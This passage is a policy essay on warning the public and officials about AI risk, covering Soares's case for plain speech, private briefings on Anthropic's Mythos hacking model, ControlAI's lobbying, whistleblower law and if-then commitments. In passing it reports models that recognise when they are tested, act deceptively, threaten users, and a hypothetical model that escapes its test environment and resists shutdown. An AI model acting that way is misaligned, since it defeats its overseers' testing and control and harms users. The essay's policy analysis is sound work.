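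Alexander mainly argues against the idea that earlier failed warnings disprove later ones. He imagines a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same advice about 250 milligrams and then 500, but the patient takes both doses without harm and decides the doctor is a fraud. The patient then takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The safe doses had shown only that the fatal dose was higher than 500 milligrams.

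Alexander thinks some critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, reasoned like the patient. They said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ computing operations and then 10²⁴, and that both had proved safe, so no one needed to listen to the advocates' worries about 10²⁵.

Alexander admits to making the same mistake. In 2024 he dismissed claims that President Biden was in mental decline, because people had said the same in 2020 and 2022 and Biden had then performed well in public. Alexander puts the chance that a man of that age develops dementia at about 4% a year, so after two years without paying attention, he should have allowed an 8% chance that Biden had developed it, whatever he thought of the accusers.

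The argument fails for risks that do not grow, as Alexander says. Someone who declares before every election that the winners will abolish democracy deserves less trust each time the winners don't, because the event does not become steadily more likely from one election to the next. The argument therefore applies to AI only if the danger rises as the systems improve. Alexander would be surprised if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That is reasonable, but a growing risk of hacking, a much smaller harm, does not show that the risk of human extinction is growing.

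Governments also need some idea of which models to worry about, and they can't get it from someone who objects to every model or warns only that one of them will eventually be dangerous.

Grace accepts that alarmists are hard to hold to account, since a bad one can excuse any number of false alarms by pointing to the low odds. She proposes collecting and scoring people's predictions. This could work for nearer milestones, but Narayanan and Kapoor's arithmetic showed that it would not work for the rarest disasters.

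### Speaking without embarrassment

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks that many people who warn about AI undermine the warning by sounding ashamed of it. He made this argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in 2025, shortly before he and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that listeners learn from an apologetic speaker that extinction is an embarrassing thing to believe in, and that they would find it easier to treat it as an obvious and serious threat if the speaker did so first.

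Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real worry in plain words, which a person can do politely. By his definition, people who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but talk to politicians only about terrorists making bioweapons lack courage, however firmly they speak.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, which more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction and to write rules to match. After the bill was vetoed, a friend who had helped draft it concluded that this advice was dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have passed.

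Soares concluded the opposite. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance was saying that it would entrench the established technology companies. Soares thought these objections showed that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary industry regulation. He argues that people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, and he thinks listeners notice the mismatch. He admits that the veto fits both interpretations.

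A plain conversation played some part in the origin of SB 1047. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a woman who had used the car ride to work out what to say explained AI risk to a state senator. The senator took her seriously and began thinking about how to help.

Soares offers the reception of his book as further evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one did not have time. But cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most elected officials declined to comment. This is weak support for a general rule, partly because praising a book is much easier than acting on it. A reader replying to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* also pointed out that a lot of effort had probably gone into getting strong quotations rather than a representative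 sample.

In the most informative reply, a commenter who had written a policy report, mostly in 2023, agreed with Soares about 2025 but recalled fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing words like "extinction" and even "AGI". Pushing too far at that time became counterproductive. By 2025, whole government offices took the subject seriously where hardly anyone had before. Soares's friend similarly cautioned that courage working in 2025 does not show it would have worked in 2023.

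Another commenter thought that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. Soares recalled expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, so he and his critics were partly judging the bill by different standards.

The same commenter believed that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. If so, this supports waiting, since officials were responding mostly to the technology rather than to warnings. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers had since done much to persuade officials. Neither could separate the effect of better AI from the effect of blunt speech. A former member of the campaign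 group PauseAI reported trying the indirect approach for about a year. PauseAI's appeals to artists over copyright, including one to a Facebook group of 80,000 people, brought in almost nobody, and the campaigner decided that extinction should always come first.

Confidence can also put people off. One person warned in a reply that when speakers treat a belief as obvious and the audience finds it contentious, listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to condescend or feign certainty.

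Another reader raised the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands attention for a tiny probability by pointing to an enormous harm. Most people hear such claims regularly and have learned to ignore them. Soares agrees that appealing to a tiny chance does damage, and lists it among the cowardly things people say when they privately think the danger is substantial. Yet Grace's argument about wolves sounds much like such an appeal to the wrong audience. A one-in-ten estimate is far too high to count as Pascal's mugging, but a one-in-a-thousand estimate may not be.

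Soares's advice is easiest to follow for people who think disaster is likely. He complains that his colleagues argue about whether the risk is 25% or 90% when they could simply say that the whole enterprise is reckless. But one commenter who leaned towards 25% could not honestly say "this should stop" without explaining what kind of stop, since a badly designed one might make things worse. By Alexander's arithmetic, anyone who leaves out the odds to sound more confident will lose trust quickly if nothing happens. A researcher can give the odds and still be blunt: "There is a one in ten chance that we lose control of these systems within three years. It probably won't happen, but nobody should be taking that chance with other people's lives."

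Some readers wanted to go further, and one argued that people who warn about advanced AI but won't call its builders evil look as if they don't believe their own warnings. By then the language included a comparison with Adolf Eichmann, and a commenter who works on AI safety at OpenAI replied that it didn't make him want to talk to the people using it. This kind of blame is likely to drive away some of the insiders best placed to give the next warning.

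Even if Soares is right about all of this, his argument is about how to warn and doesn't settle when to do it. One person who agreed with him said that the advice applies once somebody has decided to share a concern, and that this decision needs its own reasons.

### What people are entitled to know

The argument from duty would hold even if speaking plainly persuaded nobody. A surgeon who believes an operation carries a one in ten chance of death tells the patient beforehand, because the life at risk is the patient's. The surgeon does not wait for proof that this patient will die, or consider first whether the admission will hurt their own reputation. AI companies take risks that everyone else bears, mostly without having agreed to them. Since the companies keep much of their evidence private, their staff may be the only people able to say how large the risks are.

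Silence can also damage an expert's credibility. An expert who keeps quiet to stay credible is keeping people's trust by hiding something they would want to know. If people find out later, they may reasonably discount whatever that expert says next, including any reassurance.

The comparison with surgery fails in several ways. Unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, hardly anyone can opt out of advanced AI. In the replies to Soares, a biomedicine graduate said that ordinary people take an interest in AI risk and then lose heart because they can't influence it. A PauseAI volunteer answered that, despite being bad at organising, he had started a local group and had some effect on his federal representative's office. People may be entitled to information even if they can't use it, but someone who warns them treats them better by thinking about what they could do with it.

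Surgeons also base their figures on past operations, while the researcher's one in ten is a personal judgement that other well-informed people would dispute. An honest disclosure has to include that disagreement, or the public will mistake one expert's opinion for the general view among experts.

The duty to warn is hardest to defend in its absolute form, which requires experts to speak however much it damages their credibility. A premature warning can also harm the public, which will need experts it trusts when the evidence becomes stronger. The absolute duty would be right if only the experts lost by it. The risk to public trust is a reason to word warnings and state odds carefully. It justifies silence only if the loss of trust is large and lasting, which experiments can test.

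A duty to inform still needs a threshold, because an expert who tried to disclose every one-in-a-million fear would bury the serious ones. A one-in-ten chance of a danger to everyone is surely high enough. The researcher could meet the duty without a press campaign, by publishing the estimate with its reasons and answering questions truthfully. The researcher could also tell officials first, but a private warning to them would not be enough on its own, because they are not the only people at risk.

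## Warning officials in private

Telling officials first may still be a good idea. A government can start preparing before the public has heard anything, and the researcher may lose less credibility than with a public warning that gives the same lead time.

If a researcher warns officials in private and the danger doesn't appear on time, few people have a reason to trust the researcher less. But those few are the people whose trust the researcher will need for the next warning. Most dangers with a one-in-ten chance of happening never happen, and a minister who has heard several such warnings from the same person will remember the ones that didn't come true.

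People are more likely to understand and remember the odds correctly when they hear them in a conversation than when they read them in a headline. Scott Alexander's arithmetic showed that when a danger fails to appear, the person who warned of it loses far more trust if listeners have misremembered a small chance as a large one. In a meeting, the official can ask what "one in ten" means and keep a written record of it, which newspaper readers can rarely do.

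Warning officials in private also lets people share details that would be dangerous to publish. Someone who has found a way into a hospital's computers may have to demonstrate it to be believed. Officials can see the evidence in confidence and test the claim themselves.

### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

By March 2026 Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The public learned of it by accident on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. According to the draft, Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and similar models would soon exploit flaws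 much faster than defenders could respond.

Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. This made the warnings public nine days before the company announced the model. It is unclear when they began. On 10 April, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) credited Axios with reporting that they had begun at least a month earlier, but the Axios article gives no starting date. If Nolan's date is right, the warnings began about two weeks or more before the leak.

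Around the end of March, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other technology companies, and questioned them about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Citing CNBC, Varghese (2026), in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, dated the call to a week before the Mythos announcement.

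On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release its model Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave access to partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

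On the same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) disclosed the meeting three days later, when the Bank of Canada was meeting Canada's major banks.

More detailed briefings followed. On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic then briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and the committee's members in mid-May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*.

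The dates suggest that advance notice only modestly changed what officials did. The meeting with the banks is the most likely example of its effect, since officials who first heard of Mythos on the morning of 7 April could hardly have assembled the bank chiefs that day. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting undoubtedly reflected Anthropic's talks with the government. But the leak had made Mythos public twelve days earlier, and Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reports that most of the chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings. Without private notice, the Treasury could probably have held the same meeting within days. The call with the technology companies also came after the leak.

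Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release until officials "have figured everything out". But the draft that leaked in March already included a plan to start with a small group of users and give defenders a head start, so Anthropic had apparently chosen most of this restriction itself.

Officials gained more from being able to test the model. By 21 April the National Security Agency was using it and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also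 carried out all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI could not tell whether Mythos would get into a well-defended one.

An official deciding how to respond to Anthropic's claim needs this kind of evidence and needs to know its limits. The tests that produced it required access to the model, so nobody could have run them with only a press release.

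The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other infrastructure, had a worse experience. Anthropic said it had briefed the agency before launching the model, but CISA still could not use it two weeks after the launch. CISA received access in June, but Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the White House had still not set clear terms for using the model. By then, CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that former officials and industry leaders feared the agency could no longer help operators prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

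An agency can do little with an early warning if it lacks the staff to act on it. If the private warning had come a year or two earlier, instead of weeks before the launch, it would have given someone in government a reason to argue against the cuts.

The companies with early access did better. Many had been using Mythos for several weeks by the time of the announcement. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had about six months before freely downloadable models became as good at finding flaws. Most of their head start came from Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, a choice that someone who only suspects a danger doesn't have.

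Anthropic also had far better evidence than the researcher with the one-in-ten estimate. It could show officials a working model and real flaws, so its warning was early only in that the feared attacks had not yet happened. We can therefore learn little from the Mythos case about how officials treat a private warning backed by weaker evidence.

### ControlAI's briefings of parliamentarians

In December 2024, ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, began writing to UK parliamentarians to ask for meetings about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. It had no contacts in Parliament when it started.

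One of its policy advisers, García Martínez, describes the meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, usually with a colleague. About four in five knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in their offices had time to research AI.

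García Martínez learned not to open with the bare claim that AI might cause extinction, because a campaigner lacks the authority to make it convincing. The briefing began with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, whose signatories include Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies. The adviser then explained that engineers do not program modern AI line by line and cannot easily see how it works, and went on to show polls, press cuttings and examples of worrying behaviour in tests. Each 45-minute meeting led up to a request to sign a public statement, and often ended with a request for an introduction to a colleague. ControlAI's advisers also kept writing to people who had not replied, some of whom thanked them for persisting.

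An adviser who privately shows parliamentarians a list of scientists and executives who have warned about AI relies mostly on those people's credibility. If a decade passes without disaster, the parliamentarians will have as much reason to doubt the people on the list as to doubt the adviser.

The statement is also hard to prove wrong, because it gives no date or odds. It says that leading figures have called for action on extinction risk and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Leaving out a date and odds protects the signatories if the danger comes late, but it also exposes them to Mueller's complaint about forecasts that nobody can refute.

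By May 2025, a third of the legislators García Martínez had met had signed. A year later, lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. They reported that it had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them members of the Commons or the Lords. Only about three staff worked on the campaign full time.

They put the conversion rate at about 48.5%, or roughly one in two. The rate covers only politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. If all 160 meetings counted, that rate would produce about 78 signatures, so some 45 signatories probably signed another way, such as by email. The rise from one in three may reflect better briefings or AI progress during the year, but the two figures may also use different counting methods.

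The assessors are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose this, but their conclusion that the campaign deserves more money should carry somewhat less weight. They judged the campaign among the fastest and most economical of the British campaigns they compared, although the other eight asked politicians for different kinds of commitment. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, also put the number of supporters at more than 125, which gives the count some outside support.

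Parliament has since debated the subject several times. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about systems that might escape human oversight (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

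The government turned him down. According to Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026), a minister answered that the UK could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI. On 3 February, Lord Leong told the Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

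On 18 March the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a last-resort power for a minister to order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza's assessment appeared in May.

Signatures don't change the law, and a campaign can lose its supporters. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in the comparison, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. By late July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. Luciana Berger, the member of the Lords who leads the AI campaign, called this significant, but Ahmed gives no evidence that the briefings led to the appointment.

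ControlAI's work is also only partly private. Its advisers talk to politicians privately but ask them to sign publicly, and the group has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people. Still, its work shows that many legislators will listen to an alarming warning before any disaster if someone takes the time to explain it. These legislators often welcomed the chance to ask basic questions, unlike Clark's imaginary policymaker, who was too busy for the young expert. But the legislators most tired of the subject may never have agreed to a meeting.

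### Objections to private warning

Private warnings leak, as Anthropic's did. Officials will still have had some lead time, but the warner loses control of the wording. People read Anthropic's draft before the company was ready to publish it and learned of the briefings through unnamed sources. Some analysts then dismissed the limited release as marketing. The researcher should therefore word a private warning, including the odds, so that it wouldn't be embarrassing if a newspaper printed it the next day. This removes most of the harm from a leak, though it can't protect secret technical details.

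A more serious problem is that officials can ignore a private warning without answering to anyone. They do sometimes act on what they hear. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, Vance had championed deregulation but grew increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. But President Trump postponed an executive order that would have given security agencies access to the most advanced models, because he feared it might hinder innovation, and signed a weaker version in June.

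Public campaigns can work better than private warnings when they ask for a law. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support of binding climate targets. The government announced a bill 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. It helped that most politicians already accepted that the climate was changing. Even so, confidential briefings alone seem unlikely to have moved ministers so fast.

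One remedy is to keep the warning private for only a limited time. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Project Glasswing. The researcher could similarly tell officials the date when the estimate and the reasons for it will be published. Officials would then have some time to prepare and a reason to use it. This works less well for dangers that take years to prepare for, but the published estimate can leave out the details that made privacy useful.

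Private warning also favours people who can get a meeting. According to lgonza's assessment, UK ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with AI companies or groups that promote AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

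The comparison is not quite fair, as the assessors admit, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament while companies concentrated on ministers. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. But the figures do show that company representatives are likely to be present when a minister first hears about a danger. ControlAI's experience suggests that outsiders can reach legislators by persistence, but nobody has shown that this also works with the people who run departments.

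Governments can be outsiders too. For much of the year, Anthropic decided which democracies could examine Mythos, a model whose danger it considered global. The UK's institute tested the model, while Germany's cybersecurity agency could only talk to Anthropic about it, according to The Decoder. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the European Commission had tried for weeks to gain access without success. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing a successor, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

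A company can also decide how much to tell the people it meets. In April, Anthropic met the operators of Australia's energy, water, health, transport and telecommunications services and urged them to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. It did not mention that Mythos was about to arrive, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat*.

Companies often have good reasons to keep quiet about an unannounced product, and the operators could improve their defences without knowing its name. Secrecy protected little here, because Fortune had already published the name in March. But the operators weren't told how soon they might need those defences, which was the most useful part of the warning. If the briefing had been public, any journalist who had read about the leak could have pointed out the omission.

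Jack Clark defended Anthropic's briefings of the US administration by telling a Washington audience that "the government has to know about this stuff", Reuters reported. He is right, but that doesn't mean the company should decide what the government knows. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk, so it had reasons to want officials to see its models as important to national security. That doesn't make its warning false. A government can depend less on what companies choose to tell it by asking each one the same questions on a fixed schedule and by testing the models itself.

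Outsiders cannot check a private warning at all. When Anthropic published details of flaws it had already helped to fix, the security company AISLE showed that freely available models could detect several of them too. AISLE had given those models the relevant pieces of code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program, so its result was only a partial challenge. It was still useful, and AISLE could not have made it if the warning had been wholly private.

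Government testing helps only if the government publishes what it finds. AISI published its results and their limits. By contrast, the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models in August, but the White House would not release it, according to Fortune (2026). One critic objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

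A researcher who warns officials in private could publish a cryptographic hash of the warning the same day and reveal the text later, which would prove what the researcher had predicted, with what odds, and when. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the document appears, anyone can confirm that it matches. Anthropic has used this method for flaws that nobody had yet repaired. The hash would not help outsiders judge the warning before the text was released, and a dishonest researcher could hash several contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Giving a copy to a trusted third party, who could confirm that there was only one, would make this harder.

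### Confidential reports by employees

Employees can correct a company's selective account if they can do so without losing their jobs. Many AI company staff have signed agreements that limit what they may disclose. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages current and former employees from coming forward. The researcher with the one-in-ten estimate would want to know what the law protects before asking for a meeting.

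In mid-2026 the United States had no federal law written specifically to protect AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties had introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. It would prohibit companies from punishing employees who report security vulnerabilities or violations involving AI. More than twenty organisations supported the bill, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks it, showed no progress beyond its referral to committee.

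California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". This includes the risk of a model evading its developer's control, if that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

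This comes close to describing the researcher's concern, but a court might not agree that suggestive test results and a one-in-ten estimate amount to a specific and substantial danger. These provisions would not cover an engineer who came across the same results while working on something else, or a safety researcher who took them to a newspaper. Anonymity gives some protection in practice, although officials may give less weight to a warning from someone they can't question.

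From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers more kinds of workers than California's law, including contractors and former employees. But it protects reports of broken rules, so it may not cover someone who warns about a danger that their company has properly assessed and decided to accept.

The directive sets out a sensible order for reporting. Workers can go to the authorities in confidence, and if the authorities don't take appropriate action, usually within three months, the workers remain protected when they tell the public. They can also go public at once if they have good reason to think the danger is imminent. Neither California's law nor the federal bill's ban on retaliation would set a comparable deadline for officials to respond to the researcher.

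## Warnings and rules that grow stronger as evidence comes in

The researcher with the one-in-ten estimate can choose what to ask for as well as whom to tell. They might ask only for better tests now and say in advance which results would justify halting the training of new models. Companies and governments can tie their own rules to evidence in the same way. These measures impose little burden while the evidence is weak, but they help only if stronger measures follow in time.

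### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule, fixed in advance, to take a stated action if a stated sign of danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The writer of a commitment first names an ability that would make an AI model dangerous, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. They then choose tests for whether a model has that ability or is getting close, and state what protection the developer must have in place once it does. A developer that can't provide the protection in time must delay the model's release or stop developing it.

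His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He suggests setting the threshold at a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person would have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

Ideally, researchers would test whether novices with access to the model are better at making the weapon than novices without it, but nobody can safely run that experiment. Novices could practise on a harmless substitute in a laboratory, but this is slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology instead. Answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through the work, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but a good score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky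 suggests leaving a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when a model comes near the danger threshold.

From then on, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

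People who disagree about when a danger will come can agree on a rule like this. Someone who expects the ability next year expects the protection next year too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to do little more than run the tests. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) went on to propose six abilities that might deserve such preparation.

A conditional warning also protects the warner's credibility. A researcher could say, "If a model escapes from its test environment and resists our attempts to shut it down, companies should stop training larger ones." This sets no date, so several years without an incident would not make it premature. Listeners may still forget the condition, just as they may forget a stated probability.

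### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

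In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Karnofsky, who had joined the company in January 2025, led the change and explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (Karnofsky, 2026). His account is the best evidence so far of how a conditional commitment works in practice.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be much easier to "jailbreak", or trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, if the company had not made preventing this a public goal in its policy. The protections required many departments to cooperate and annoyed some customers, and the public goal made it harder for any department to put the work off.

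But the tests did not give clear answers. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to make such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after much further work that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". He had once imagined a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to avoid endangering anyone, but late enough for its warning to persuade governments. He now thinks that was a mistake, and expects that if Anthropic had paused alone in the grey zone, people would mostly have seen it as "crying wolf".

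Tests can make a model look less capable or more capable than it is. A model may show a dangerous ability only when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools, and it may pass a test because it has memorised similar questions. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the researcher's own worry, a loss of control, even harder to test for.

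Protection can also take longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the protection against it takes a year to build. The developer must start when its models are three doublings away from the dangerous level, at an eighth of it. If the protection takes two years, the developer must start at one sixty-fourth. At that point few people will believe the danger justifies an expensive programme, which is the problem the commitment was meant to solve.

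Anthropic faced a gap like this. People generally thought its old policy would require it to protect its most capable models from theft by state-backed hackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. He thought that less careful competitors would carry on.

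Companies that set their own thresholds can also move them. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would trigger a pause. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the temptation. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It has kept its existing protections and presents the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

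Critics answered that this showed the promise had never been worth much. In the replies to the post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and argued that nobody has committed to anything if they can rewrite the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had written about escape clauses from the start. His 2024 proposal includes one for a company whose less careful rivals are close to overtaking it. Williams and Freund also point to an escape clause in Anthropic's old policy, but they fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding.

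*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, lists commitments that people might have written in 2020. One would have called for a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and the post concludes that companies should now pause.

If models have met a trigger without causing serious harm, the trigger may have been a bad one, but a company that discards every trigger when its models reach it will never pause.

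Developers would find it harder to move a threshold fixed in law than one they set themselves. Karnofsky wrote in February that no regulation had come close to requiring ambitious protections, or a pause under stated conditions. The laws based on company frameworks mostly require developers to publish and follow their own rules. In November, Amodei was still asking for a US federal law that would let the government block dangerous models.

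### Rules that produce evidence

Anthropic remained in the grey zone because nobody had good enough evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that insist on strong evidence before making any rules can prevent people from collecting it.

Companies choose which of their evidence to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on them, so outside researchers could not learn which decisions had caused them. Companies even have a reason not to write dangers down, since lawyers warn them that an opponent could use the documents in court. It is also easier to find evidence of harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

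Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. They invite readers to guess the origin of three unlabelled statements. The first is from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

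The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the critics of AI regulation are wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

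"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and keep a register of the most advanced models. Developers would assess the risks of their models, hire or admit independent assessors, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors, which would give companies a reason to keep good records. Registering a harmless model would only cause its developer some unnecessary paperwork.

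By their count, the EU fully met nine of the goals in February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States each fully met one, by having an AI institute. California's SB 53 has since covered some of the others.

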